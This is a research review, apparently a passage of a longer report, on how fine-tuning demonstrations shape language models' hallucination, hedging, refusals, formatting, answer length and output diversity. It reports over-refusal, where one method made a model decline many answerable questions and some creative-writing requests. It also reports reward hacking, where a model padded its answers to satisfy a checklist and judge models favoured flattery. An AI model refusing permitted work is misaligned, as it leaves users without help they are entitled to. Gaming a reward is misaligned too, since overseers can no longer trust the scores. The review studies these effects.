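*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. This is probably because a model that can't recall when a market was founded can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers look like, perhaps a year in the 1800s. When someone asks about another obscure market, it produces a plausible year, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess".

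In one test of this idea, researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B, so the results isolate the effect of SFT. In one version of a multiple-choice dataset, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split, whatever the right answer was.

For trivia questions, they compared three sets of demonstrations:

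- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers spread at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The last two models saw the same number of admissions of ignorance, as in the worked example, and only the placement made them informative.

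Becker and colleagues later tested this on longer answers. They trained three copies of Qwen3 4B on the same prompts and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model already knew. Each set had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each copy for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals, out of 500 | Share of claims supported, when it answered | Supported claims |
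|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 40% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39% | 3,680 |

All the improvement in accuracy came between 50% and 100%. The difference in refusals is more striking, because all three copies trained on the same 302 refusals. This fits what Kang and colleagues found. When the ordinary answers contain only known facts, the training data pairs unfamiliar prompts mainly with refusals. When those answers also contain unknown facts, the data includes many examples of answering unfamiliar prompts anyway. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and some of the higher accuracy probably comes from declining the hardest biographies.

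Unknown facts in demonstrations can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other facts it had known reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data left out the unknown facts.

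Kaplan and colleagues think the new facts interfere with similar stored facts, and they doubt that a learned habit of guessing is the cause. They taught the model up to a million made-up facts about which country a place is in. When the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When the names were random codes, it fell by at most 4 points, although the model had learned as many new facts.

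This is good evidence that interference explains the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. The model had reliably answered all the test questions before, so it had little need to guess. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, studied questions the model could never answer. A developer who trains a model on unknown facts may therefore cause both forgetting and guessing.

### Putting hedges where the model is unsure

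Early methods tested the model first and used the results to decide how much confidence it should be trained to express. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems as a percentage, using its success rate on each type of problem as the target. R-Tuning, from 2023, added "I am sure" to the training answers for questions the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest.

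In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used more natural wording. They had the assistant Qwen3 8B answer each of 200 questions ten times, then sorted the questions into five confidence levels by how much the answers differed in meaning. GPT-5 and three other models wrote 40 answers per question at the matching level, from flat statements to refusals, for a total of 8,000 demonstrations. These models were given the correct answer, so even the hesitant demonstrations stated it. If Kang and colleagues are right, this should teach Qwen to guess in hesitant language when a question is unfamiliar, which is a reasonable goal.

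To score the results, a small model converted the wording of each answer into a number. The table gives ECE (lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better, and 0.5 is chance):

| Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, no instructions | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Wording, with a prompt to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
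| Wording after SFT, no instructions | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
| Stated percentage | 0.807 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.569 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

Before SFT, the model's hedges on NQ-Open were no better than random. Afterwards, they were about as informative as the agreement among ten answers, which takes ten times as much computing to obtain. The training questions all came from SimpleQA, so the skill carried over to a new dataset.

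The gain on SimpleQA was small, and simply asking the model to hedge worked better. SimpleQA is much harder (GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of it right), so a small model should hedge on most of its answers. The training labels may be part of the problem. They were based on how often the model's answers agreed, so a wrong answer repeated ten times would be labelled as confident. This method was badly calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.486.

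Prompting a model to hedge can be a strong alternative for some models. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.54 to 0.20 but hardly changed GPT-5's.

### Rewriting answers instead of training

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, add hedges after the model has answered, so their method involves no fine-tuning. It works as follows:

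1. Sample 20 answers, find the largest group with the same meaning, and estimate confidence from the size of the group.
2. Correct this estimate with a curve fitted to questions whose answers are known.
3. Find five hedging phrases that readers would interpret as close to the corrected confidence.
4. Have another model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

They used 30% of each dataset to fit the curve and the rest to test it. They compared the method with a prompt to hedge, using a version of ECE that allows for readers interpreting the same phrase differently:

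| | MMLU: original | MMLU: prompt to hedge | MMLU: rewritten | TruthfulQA: original | TruthfulQA: prompt to hedge | TruthfulQA: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.113 | 0.374 | 0.350 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.190 | 0.199 | 0.092 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.145 | 0.442 | 0.413 | 0.247 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.089 | 0.392 | 0.375 | 0.179 |
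| Gemma 4 31B | 0.284 | 0.146 | 0.080 | 0.209 | 0.204 | 0.096 |

Rewriting gave the lowest error in all ten cases, while the prompt to hedge made a large difference in only one. The rewritten hedges were only moderately informative, with average AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore probably came from making overconfident answers more hesitant in general.

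The correction also worked on subjects it wasn't fitted to. A curve fitted to MMLU reduced the error on TruthfulQA by 34%, and one fitted to a reading-comprehension set reduced it by 50%, compared with 45% for a curve fitted to TruthfulQA itself. The models were overconfident on all three datasets, so a correction that lowered their confidence on one helped on the others. The same correction could increase the error on a subject where a model is underconfident.

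The main weakness is that no people read the rewritten answers. Three language models stood in for readers, and the same three had scored the hedging phrases. Yeh and colleagues did check these models against human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected.

### Declining too often

A model should decline to answer when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, so the decision depends on the stakes as well as the model's confidence. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this scoring, answering beats declining on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%. The model learned to decline unfamiliar questions. When declining also scored −3, it learned to guess.

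Demonstrations of refusal teach a model to decline when its confidence is below some threshold, but nobody states what that threshold is, and the user can't change it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a model to state its confidence, then declining to answer whenever the stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. Using the same model, someone checking a drug dose could set the threshold at 95%, and someone playing a quiz could set it at 30%.

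Becker and colleagues show that a strict threshold can remove many supported claims along with the unsupported ones. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, edits the demonstrations to remove every claim the base model can't recall, and substitutes a refusal if too little is left. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same prompts, it cut unsupported claims in the 500 biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also roughly halved supported claims, from 5,061 to 2,561, and raised refusals from 4 to 252. A popular measure of factual accuracy counts each refusal as a perfect answer, so the model's score more than doubled, from 34 to 76.

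On a test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about invented things, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 51% to 79%. But judging from the published figures, the model also declined 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%, so its overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points. With Recall Rewrite, the model also refused some requests that hardly depend on knowledge. On IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

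Olmo 3 7B learned to decline requests for biographies mainly through preference training. After ordinary SFT on a large public dataset, it declined 9 of the 500 requests, compared with 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 31% to 52%.

### How readers interpret hedges

Even a well-placed hedge works only if readers take it as intended. According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. They also take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is more serious, such as deafness rather than insomnia. Percentages are less ambiguous, but they can suggest a precision the model doesn't have.

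Averaging hides much of this disagreement among readers. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences, then kept only the 12,762 that fell close to the average rating for each level of confidence. The remaining ratings therefore agree more closely than readers do, and a model could match them and still mislead many of its users.

Interpretation also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in English and in French, German or Japanese. Separately, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used strong wording such as "I'm certain":

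| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the other two. It is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different questions.

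GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its answers in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. But Japanese readers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese. A model trained on demonstrations translated from English could therefore give Japanese readers too little warning, even if every hedge is in the right place.

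Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. So removing words like "definitely" from demonstrations would not make readers more careful.

### When a scoring rule does better

The SFT loss is poorly suited to teaching percentages. If the demonstrated confidence is 90%, the loss treats "80%" and "10%" as equally wrong, since neither is the demonstrated token. A scoring rule penalizes a stated confidence by its distance from the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one in reinforcement learning. Their model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and receives

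reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score from the previous section, which on average costs the model least when it states its true chance of being right. The model can't gain by giving answers it knows are wrong, because the reward for being right outweighs anything it could save on the penalty.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, then tested it there and on six other datasets:

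| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule made the model's confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers, and part of the improvement extended to new subjects. However, Damani and colleagues didn't compare it with SFT on hedged demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how much better it would be than a method like Tao and colleagues'.

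Reinforcement learning should have an advantage over SFT when the model's abilities are changing, because it scores the answers the model gives now, while demonstrations record what the model knew when someone tested it. *LoVeC* (2025) notes that in long answers, reinforcement learning can adjust the content and the confidence together, whereas SFT teaches the model to attach a score to a fixed text.

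Some of the advantage comes from the scoring rule and doesn't require reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model directly on a Brier score calculated from the probability it gives each possible confidence percentage. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is needed when training reveals only whether the chosen action was right. If the correct answer is known, applying the scoring rule directly gives the same result with less random variation.

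Reinforcement learning also has a weakness that demonstrations can fix. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's use of each percentage in proportion to how often the model gives it, so a model that almost never gives 30% learns very slowly when to do so. When Qwen3 8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

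Their remedy is a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and either 100% if the answer was right or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. Training uses an equal number of examples for each target, so the model gets practice at stating low confidence. It learns the reasoning only from the right answers. Starting from this model improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same.

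Damani and colleagues also tried SFT first, using 500 examples in which DeepSeek R1 wrote the discussion of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration of any method on mathematics, but accuracy on other subjects fell considerably. The source of the training text may explain why Wang and colleagues got a different result, since they trained their model on its own answers and changed only the stated confidence.

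## Can demonstrations change length, lists and punctuation?

Demonstrations can easily change the length and formatting of a model's answers. In one controlled experiment, a model's longest answers were about as long as its longest demonstrations. Demonstrations probably also affect punctuation, such as how often a model uses em dashes, but the evidence comes mostly from finished assistants and doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

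### Why layout is easy to learn

Every demonstration has a layout, so 1,000 demonstrations give the model 1,000 examples of layout. Layout depends little on content, since a numbered list can hold sleep tips or tax advice. The comparison of base and tuned models also suggested that the first few words of a response largely determine its layout.

Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and the model opens with "Here" 65% of the time and "Keep" 35% of the time. With invented figures, the chance of a list might develop like this:

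| Answer so far | Chance that it becomes a list |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 60% |
| Here | 85% |
| Here are five tips: | 99% |
| Keep | 15% |
| Keep regular hours and avoid caffeine | 5% |

The word "five" also leads the model to write five items. Once it has written "1. Keep regular hours" and started a new line, it will almost certainly write "2." next, because numbered lists on the web rarely have only one item.

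Now suppose SFT on answers that open with an ordinary sentence lowers the chance that an answer starts with "Here" to 20% and changes nothing else. The share of answers with lists falls by half, to 0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 15% = 29%.

The length of an answer depends on whether the model stops or continues at the end of each sentence. If it stops with probability p each time, its answers average 1/p sentences, which is ten if p is 0.1 and five if p is 0.2. Short demonstrations raise p. But the model can still miss a good place to stop, as *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) shows. After SFT on descriptions of the requested length, 253 of the model's longer descriptions ran past 40 words. Of these, 233 had completed a sentence between 30 and 40 words and then continued.

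Punctuation involves even more decisions, much as promotional tone does, because a writer can put an em dash at almost any break between clauses.

### Markdown and em dashes

Chatbots lay out their answers in markdown, a simple markup in which a number sign makes a heading, asterisks make bold text and hyphens make bullet points. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 assistants from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set with no restrictions and another with an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. These are the rates per 1,000 words for seven of the models:

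| | Markdown features, no restrictions | Em dashes, no restrictions | Em dashes, told not to use markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, 11 of the 12 models used no markdown, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used only a little. In a separate run, Freeburg also told four models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.6.

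Freeburg argues that the em dash is "markdown leaking into prose". Markdown uses hyphens and rows of dashes to mark boundaries, and a model that learns this in pretraining may do something similar in ordinary sentences. Telling the model not to use markdown then doesn't remove the em dash, because it is also normal punctuation.

The results support this only in part. The instruction didn't mention dashes, yet it nearly eliminated them from Claude Opus 4.6's output, which shouldn't happen if models treat the dash as ordinary punctuation. Without the instruction, the model used many dashes and very little markdown. Other explanations are at least as plausible. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) suggests that models may have picked up the habit from heavily edited professional prose. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to disprove, because it can explain a high rate by saying post-training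 amplified the habit and a low rate by saying post-training suppressed it.

Using many em dashes isn't necessarily a sign of AI. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

To see what post-training changed, Freeburg compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Words written | Em dashes | Markdown features |
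|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8,186 | 4 | 28 |
| Post-trained model | 9,241 | 0 | 5 |

The base model used more markdown than the assistant, though many users would expect the opposite. The prompts asked for essays, which call for prose, so the assistant may have been better at following the prompt. Post-training might have increased the use of lists if the prompts had been practical questions.

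The comparison is also small, so one or two base-model essays full of bullet points could account for most of the 28 features. In the main experiment, the same post-trained Llama model used 1.9 markdown features per 1,000 words, over three times its rate in this comparison, so the rate varies a good deal between runs. One researcher ran the comparison with one base model, and nobody has repeated it on a model family whose post-training increases dash use. Freeburg attributes the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback but uses that term for post-training as a whole, so the effect of SFT remains unknown.

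### How demonstrations set the length of answers

The evidence on length is much better, because several experiments varied only the demonstrations. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, wanted to know why assistants at the time rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when users asked for 10,000. They took the base model GLM-4-9B and about 180,000 demonstrations, and trained three copies after removing every answer above a certain length:

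| Longest demonstration allowed | Share of demonstrations kept | Longest answers from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third sets differ by only about 3,400 demonstrations, yet the model's maximum output length doubled. Pretraining had already included much longer texts, so the demonstrations were what limited its output length. Removing long answers also removes the requests that call for them, such as essay requests, so some of the effect may come from a lack of training on those tasks.

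Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 demonstrations, each 2,000 to 32,000 words long, and the resulting models could write more than 10,000 words. GPT-4o had produced these long answers by planning each one and then writing it a paragraph at a time. An existing assistant's ordinary answers wouldn't have worked, because they have the same length limit.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested whether long demonstrations also make a model better. From Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations, they kept the 1,000 with the longest answers. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on these and on other sets, then had a judge model compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's:

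| Demonstrations | Average answer, in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 from Alpaca | 586 | 2.7% |
| The 1,000 from Alpaca that GPT-3.5 rated highest | 745 | 2.7% |
| LIMA's 1,000 | 1,360 | 2.7% |
| The 1,000 longest from Alpaca | 1,810 | 3.2% |
| The same 1,000, improved by GPT-3.5 | 1,732 | 6.0% |

In one test, training a model on the longest demonstrations tripled the length of its answers but barely changed its win rate. After GPT-3.5 improved the style, structure and detail of those demonstrations, training on them nearly doubled the win rate, even though the model's answers got slightly shorter.

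People preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time, although Zhao and colleagues had told them to ignore length. The second model still lost when the researchers made it write at least 150 tokens, but this is a weak control because preventing a model from stopping is likely to produce padding.

Demonstrations affect a model's average answer length less directly than its maximum length. LIMA's answers are more than twice as long as the longest ones from Alpaca, but models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. This may be because a model learns how length depends on the request, and the two sets contain different requests.

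Later work gives some reasons why long demonstrations help. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) checked 50 of GPT-4's judgments. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 preferred the more detailed one. The researchers agreed that the detail was helpful. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of distinct features it activates inside a model, but also found that choosing the longest demonstrations isn't always best.

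Long demonstrations can also give a model unwanted habits. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding long reasoning traces to the SFT data of a chat model improved its scores in science and mathematics. But the model also began to talk to itself and backtrack in its answers, and the developers judged this unnatural for general chat.

Concise training data makes answers shorter. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that models trained on its concise data answered questions about images in about 30 tokens on average. Qwen3.5-4B, a rival model of similar size, used 1,284 tokens and was about one percentage point more accurate. Qwen reasons at length before answering, so a fairer comparison is with DatologyAI's own model trained on the original data. That model was 14 points less accurate than the one trained on concise data and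 needed 2.3 times as much computing per correct answer. The curation changed more than length, so brevity doesn't necessarily explain the gain in accuracy.

### Consistent style across demonstrations

If half the demonstrations answer a certain kind of question with a list and half with a paragraph, the model learns to use each about half the time. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more consistent style makes SFT work better. They took answers written by many people, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them without changing the content, and also had it answer the same prompts from scratch. The rewrites were more alike in wording and structure than the original answers, and the answers written from scratch were also more alike in their approach to the problem.

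They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general questions and CodeLlama 7B on programming questions:

| | Human answers | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: GPT-4's rating of the demonstrations' correctness | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| General: win rate of the trained model | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Programming: GPT-4's rating of the demonstrations' correctness | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
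| Programming: problems solved at the first attempt | 26.6% | 29.8% | 31.0% |

The demonstrations were about equally correct, and models trained on the more consistent ones performed better. A chat model judged the general answers and may have favored a chatbot's style, but the programming scores came from running the code.

These sets differ in more than consistency. One model's text may also be easier for another model to learn from. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model to pick consistent demonstrations from existing data. When every answer came from GPT-3.5, training on the ranking model's choices usually gave results only 1 to 3 percentage points better than other selection methods did. The ranking model helped more when the answers came from mixed sources. OLMo 7B had a win rate of 3.9% after training on 320,000 demonstrations, and 5.6% after training on the 5,000 that the ranking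 model scored highest.

Consistency also can't make up for bad answers. Programming answers by Llama 2 13B were very consistent but often wrong, and training on them was no better than training on the human-written ones.

A consistent style can include different layouts for different requests. In demonstrations, a developer could use numbered lists for step-by-step instructions and paragraphs for explanations, which would teach the model when to use each. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

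### How preference training amplifies layout and length

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* how easily preference training can magnify a habit that SFT started. They trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons, none of which contained lists or bold text. When two answers differed only in whether they used a list, the model scored the one with the list higher 51% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons in which the list won (0.7% of the data) raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same share of comparisons in which bold text won raised the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

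They then used such reward models to train assistants. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. In another experiment, they started from an SFT checkpoint that used much less formatting. Methods that kept scoring the model's newest answers, including repeated rounds of DPO, increased its formatting more than a single round of DPO did. This is probably because it is easier to raise the score by adding a list than by improving the content.

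Removing every comparison that contained lists or bold text discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Training the reward model to score format separately from quality worked better, reducing its preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with no loss of accuracy.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models' preferences with people's. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then had people, four reward models and three judge models choose the better version. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Overall, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons.

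Models and people disagreed least about structure, at about 15% for the reward models, because people also liked the lists. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. So the models' preference for lists partly reflects what people want, at least for short, single questions, but their preference for vague answers does not. Judge models also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

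Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra comparisons in which the exaggerated version lost. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, because the reward models' preference for lists had already matched people's.

Answers can get much longer in later training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2024 study in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback made over SFT. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the model learned to satisfy a checklist. Longer answers tend to meet more checklist items, but they also contain more claims that could be wrong.

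Preference training doesn't always make answers longer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a model whose answer to one question shrank from 28 words to 15 after ordinary DPO, because the rejected answers in its training data were long. Some newer reward models also seem to penalize length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model built on Llama 8B picked the right answer to school mathematics problems 81% of the time when that answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. An older model did better when the right answer was verbose.

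### Demonstrations compared with instructions

An instruction is the easier way to remove markdown, as Freeburg's results show, but someone has to include it in every conversation. Demonstrations change the model's default style. Default length varies widely between current assistants. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found that, with no length limit, average answers to the same questions ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. Greater ability doesn't seem to explain such differences. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently briefer or wordier on prompts that call for brief answers.

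Instructions are better at making an answer shorter than at making it longer. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* found that every model's average length stayed within every word limit. But when the limit was 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 and Grok 4 only 280. Both averages complied, since the limit only set a maximum, but the difference shows how strongly default length persists.

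With older models, even a direct request for a longer answer could fail. Zhao and colleagues couldn't find a prompt that changed the length of their Llama 2 models' answers, although some prompts worked on Mistral. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a Gemma model never wrote an answer of the requested length when asked for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Many more answers were long enough when the researchers trained a new word to stand in for "ensure" in the request, so the model could write at that length even though the ordinary wording didn't get it to.

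Demonstrations can also teach a model to follow length instructions more precisely. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) fine-tuned models on requests for a certain length, paired with answers that met them. After SFT, answers missed the target by about 6% on average. In further preference training, one method halved this error and another increased it. The skill didn't carry over to word-count targets, which weren't used in training.

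Instructions about format can also reduce accuracy. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, gave models multiple-choice questions and asked for either the letter of the answer or its text. ChatGPT's accuracy differed by 19 percentage points between the two. Its accuracy also varied with how it had to mark its final answer, for example in bold or in quotation marks. The standard deviation across seven of these formats was about 15 points. The researchers tried putting examples in the prompt, repeating the instruction and fine-tuning on answers in each format, and reduced the standard deviation to less than one point.

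A developer who wants plain paragraphs by default could use them in most demonstrations and include some in which the user asks for a list, a table or a certain length and gets it. Without those exceptions, the model might learn to write paragraphs even when someone asks for a table. To reduce em dashes, the developer should rewrite the sentences that contain them. Replacing each dash with a comma would leave many sentences badly punctuated, and the model would learn to punctuate that way.

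## Does fine-tuning make a model's answers more alike?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. SFT can cause most of this narrowing or very little of it, depending on the demonstrations. In one version of Olmo 3, SFT removed 62% of the variety in meaning. In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, preference training seems to have narrowed the answers more than SFT did. SFT can make answers more varied if the demonstrations are more varied than the model's own answers.

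Some loss of variety is welcome. A model should answer Paris every time someone asks for the capital of France, but a user who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same idea worded ten ways.

### Different words and different ideas

Lexical diversity is how much a set of answers differs in wording, and semantic diversity is how much it differs in meaning. To measure semantic diversity, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The usual score is the average distance between pairs:

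semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

Suppose two models each write three metaphors about time. With invented similarities:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Time is a river. Time is a thief. Time is a worm. | Time is a river. Hours flow past like a stream. We drift on the current of the years. |
| Distinct words | 6 of 12 (50%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
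| Similarity of the three pairs | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Model B uses a larger vocabulary, but its answers all express the same idea. It would still score as more varied in a study that counted distinct words.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They removed any reasoning before measuring diversity, so the scores cover only the final answers.

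The reasoning version of Olmo 3 had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The conversational version builds on that SFT checkpoint, with a second round on data from a wider range of sources. Six other checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

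| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Conversational version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The 38% loss is the net result of both rounds of SFT. The first round removed 62% of the variety, and the second restored some of it on average, though answers became even more alike on IFEval and on a set of real user requests. Nobody trained the base model directly on the broader data, so we don't know how much variety that data alone would have removed.

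Karouzos and colleagues blame the larger loss on having only two teachers, whose answers cover a small part of what a model could say. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning.

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. Another measure, the Vendi score, converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, which could range from 1 to 16 in this experiment. On average, it fell from 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished ones, and for stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The lexical diversity of the reasoning version's stories, however, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of that rise may come from the base model repeating itself within a story, which lowers its score.

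The stories also got better, with GPT-4.1 mini picking those from both finished versions over the base model's about 97% of the time. The checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning kept most of their variety, but their stories were about as good as the base model's. They also solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning version. They may have kept their variety largely because training had changed them less.

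Turning off reasoning in the reasoning version did not generally restore variety. Diversity roughly doubled on the three summarization tasks in Karouzos and colleagues' own scores, although they say that turning off reasoning never restored it. The summaries also became much worse, so the added diversity was hardly useful.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

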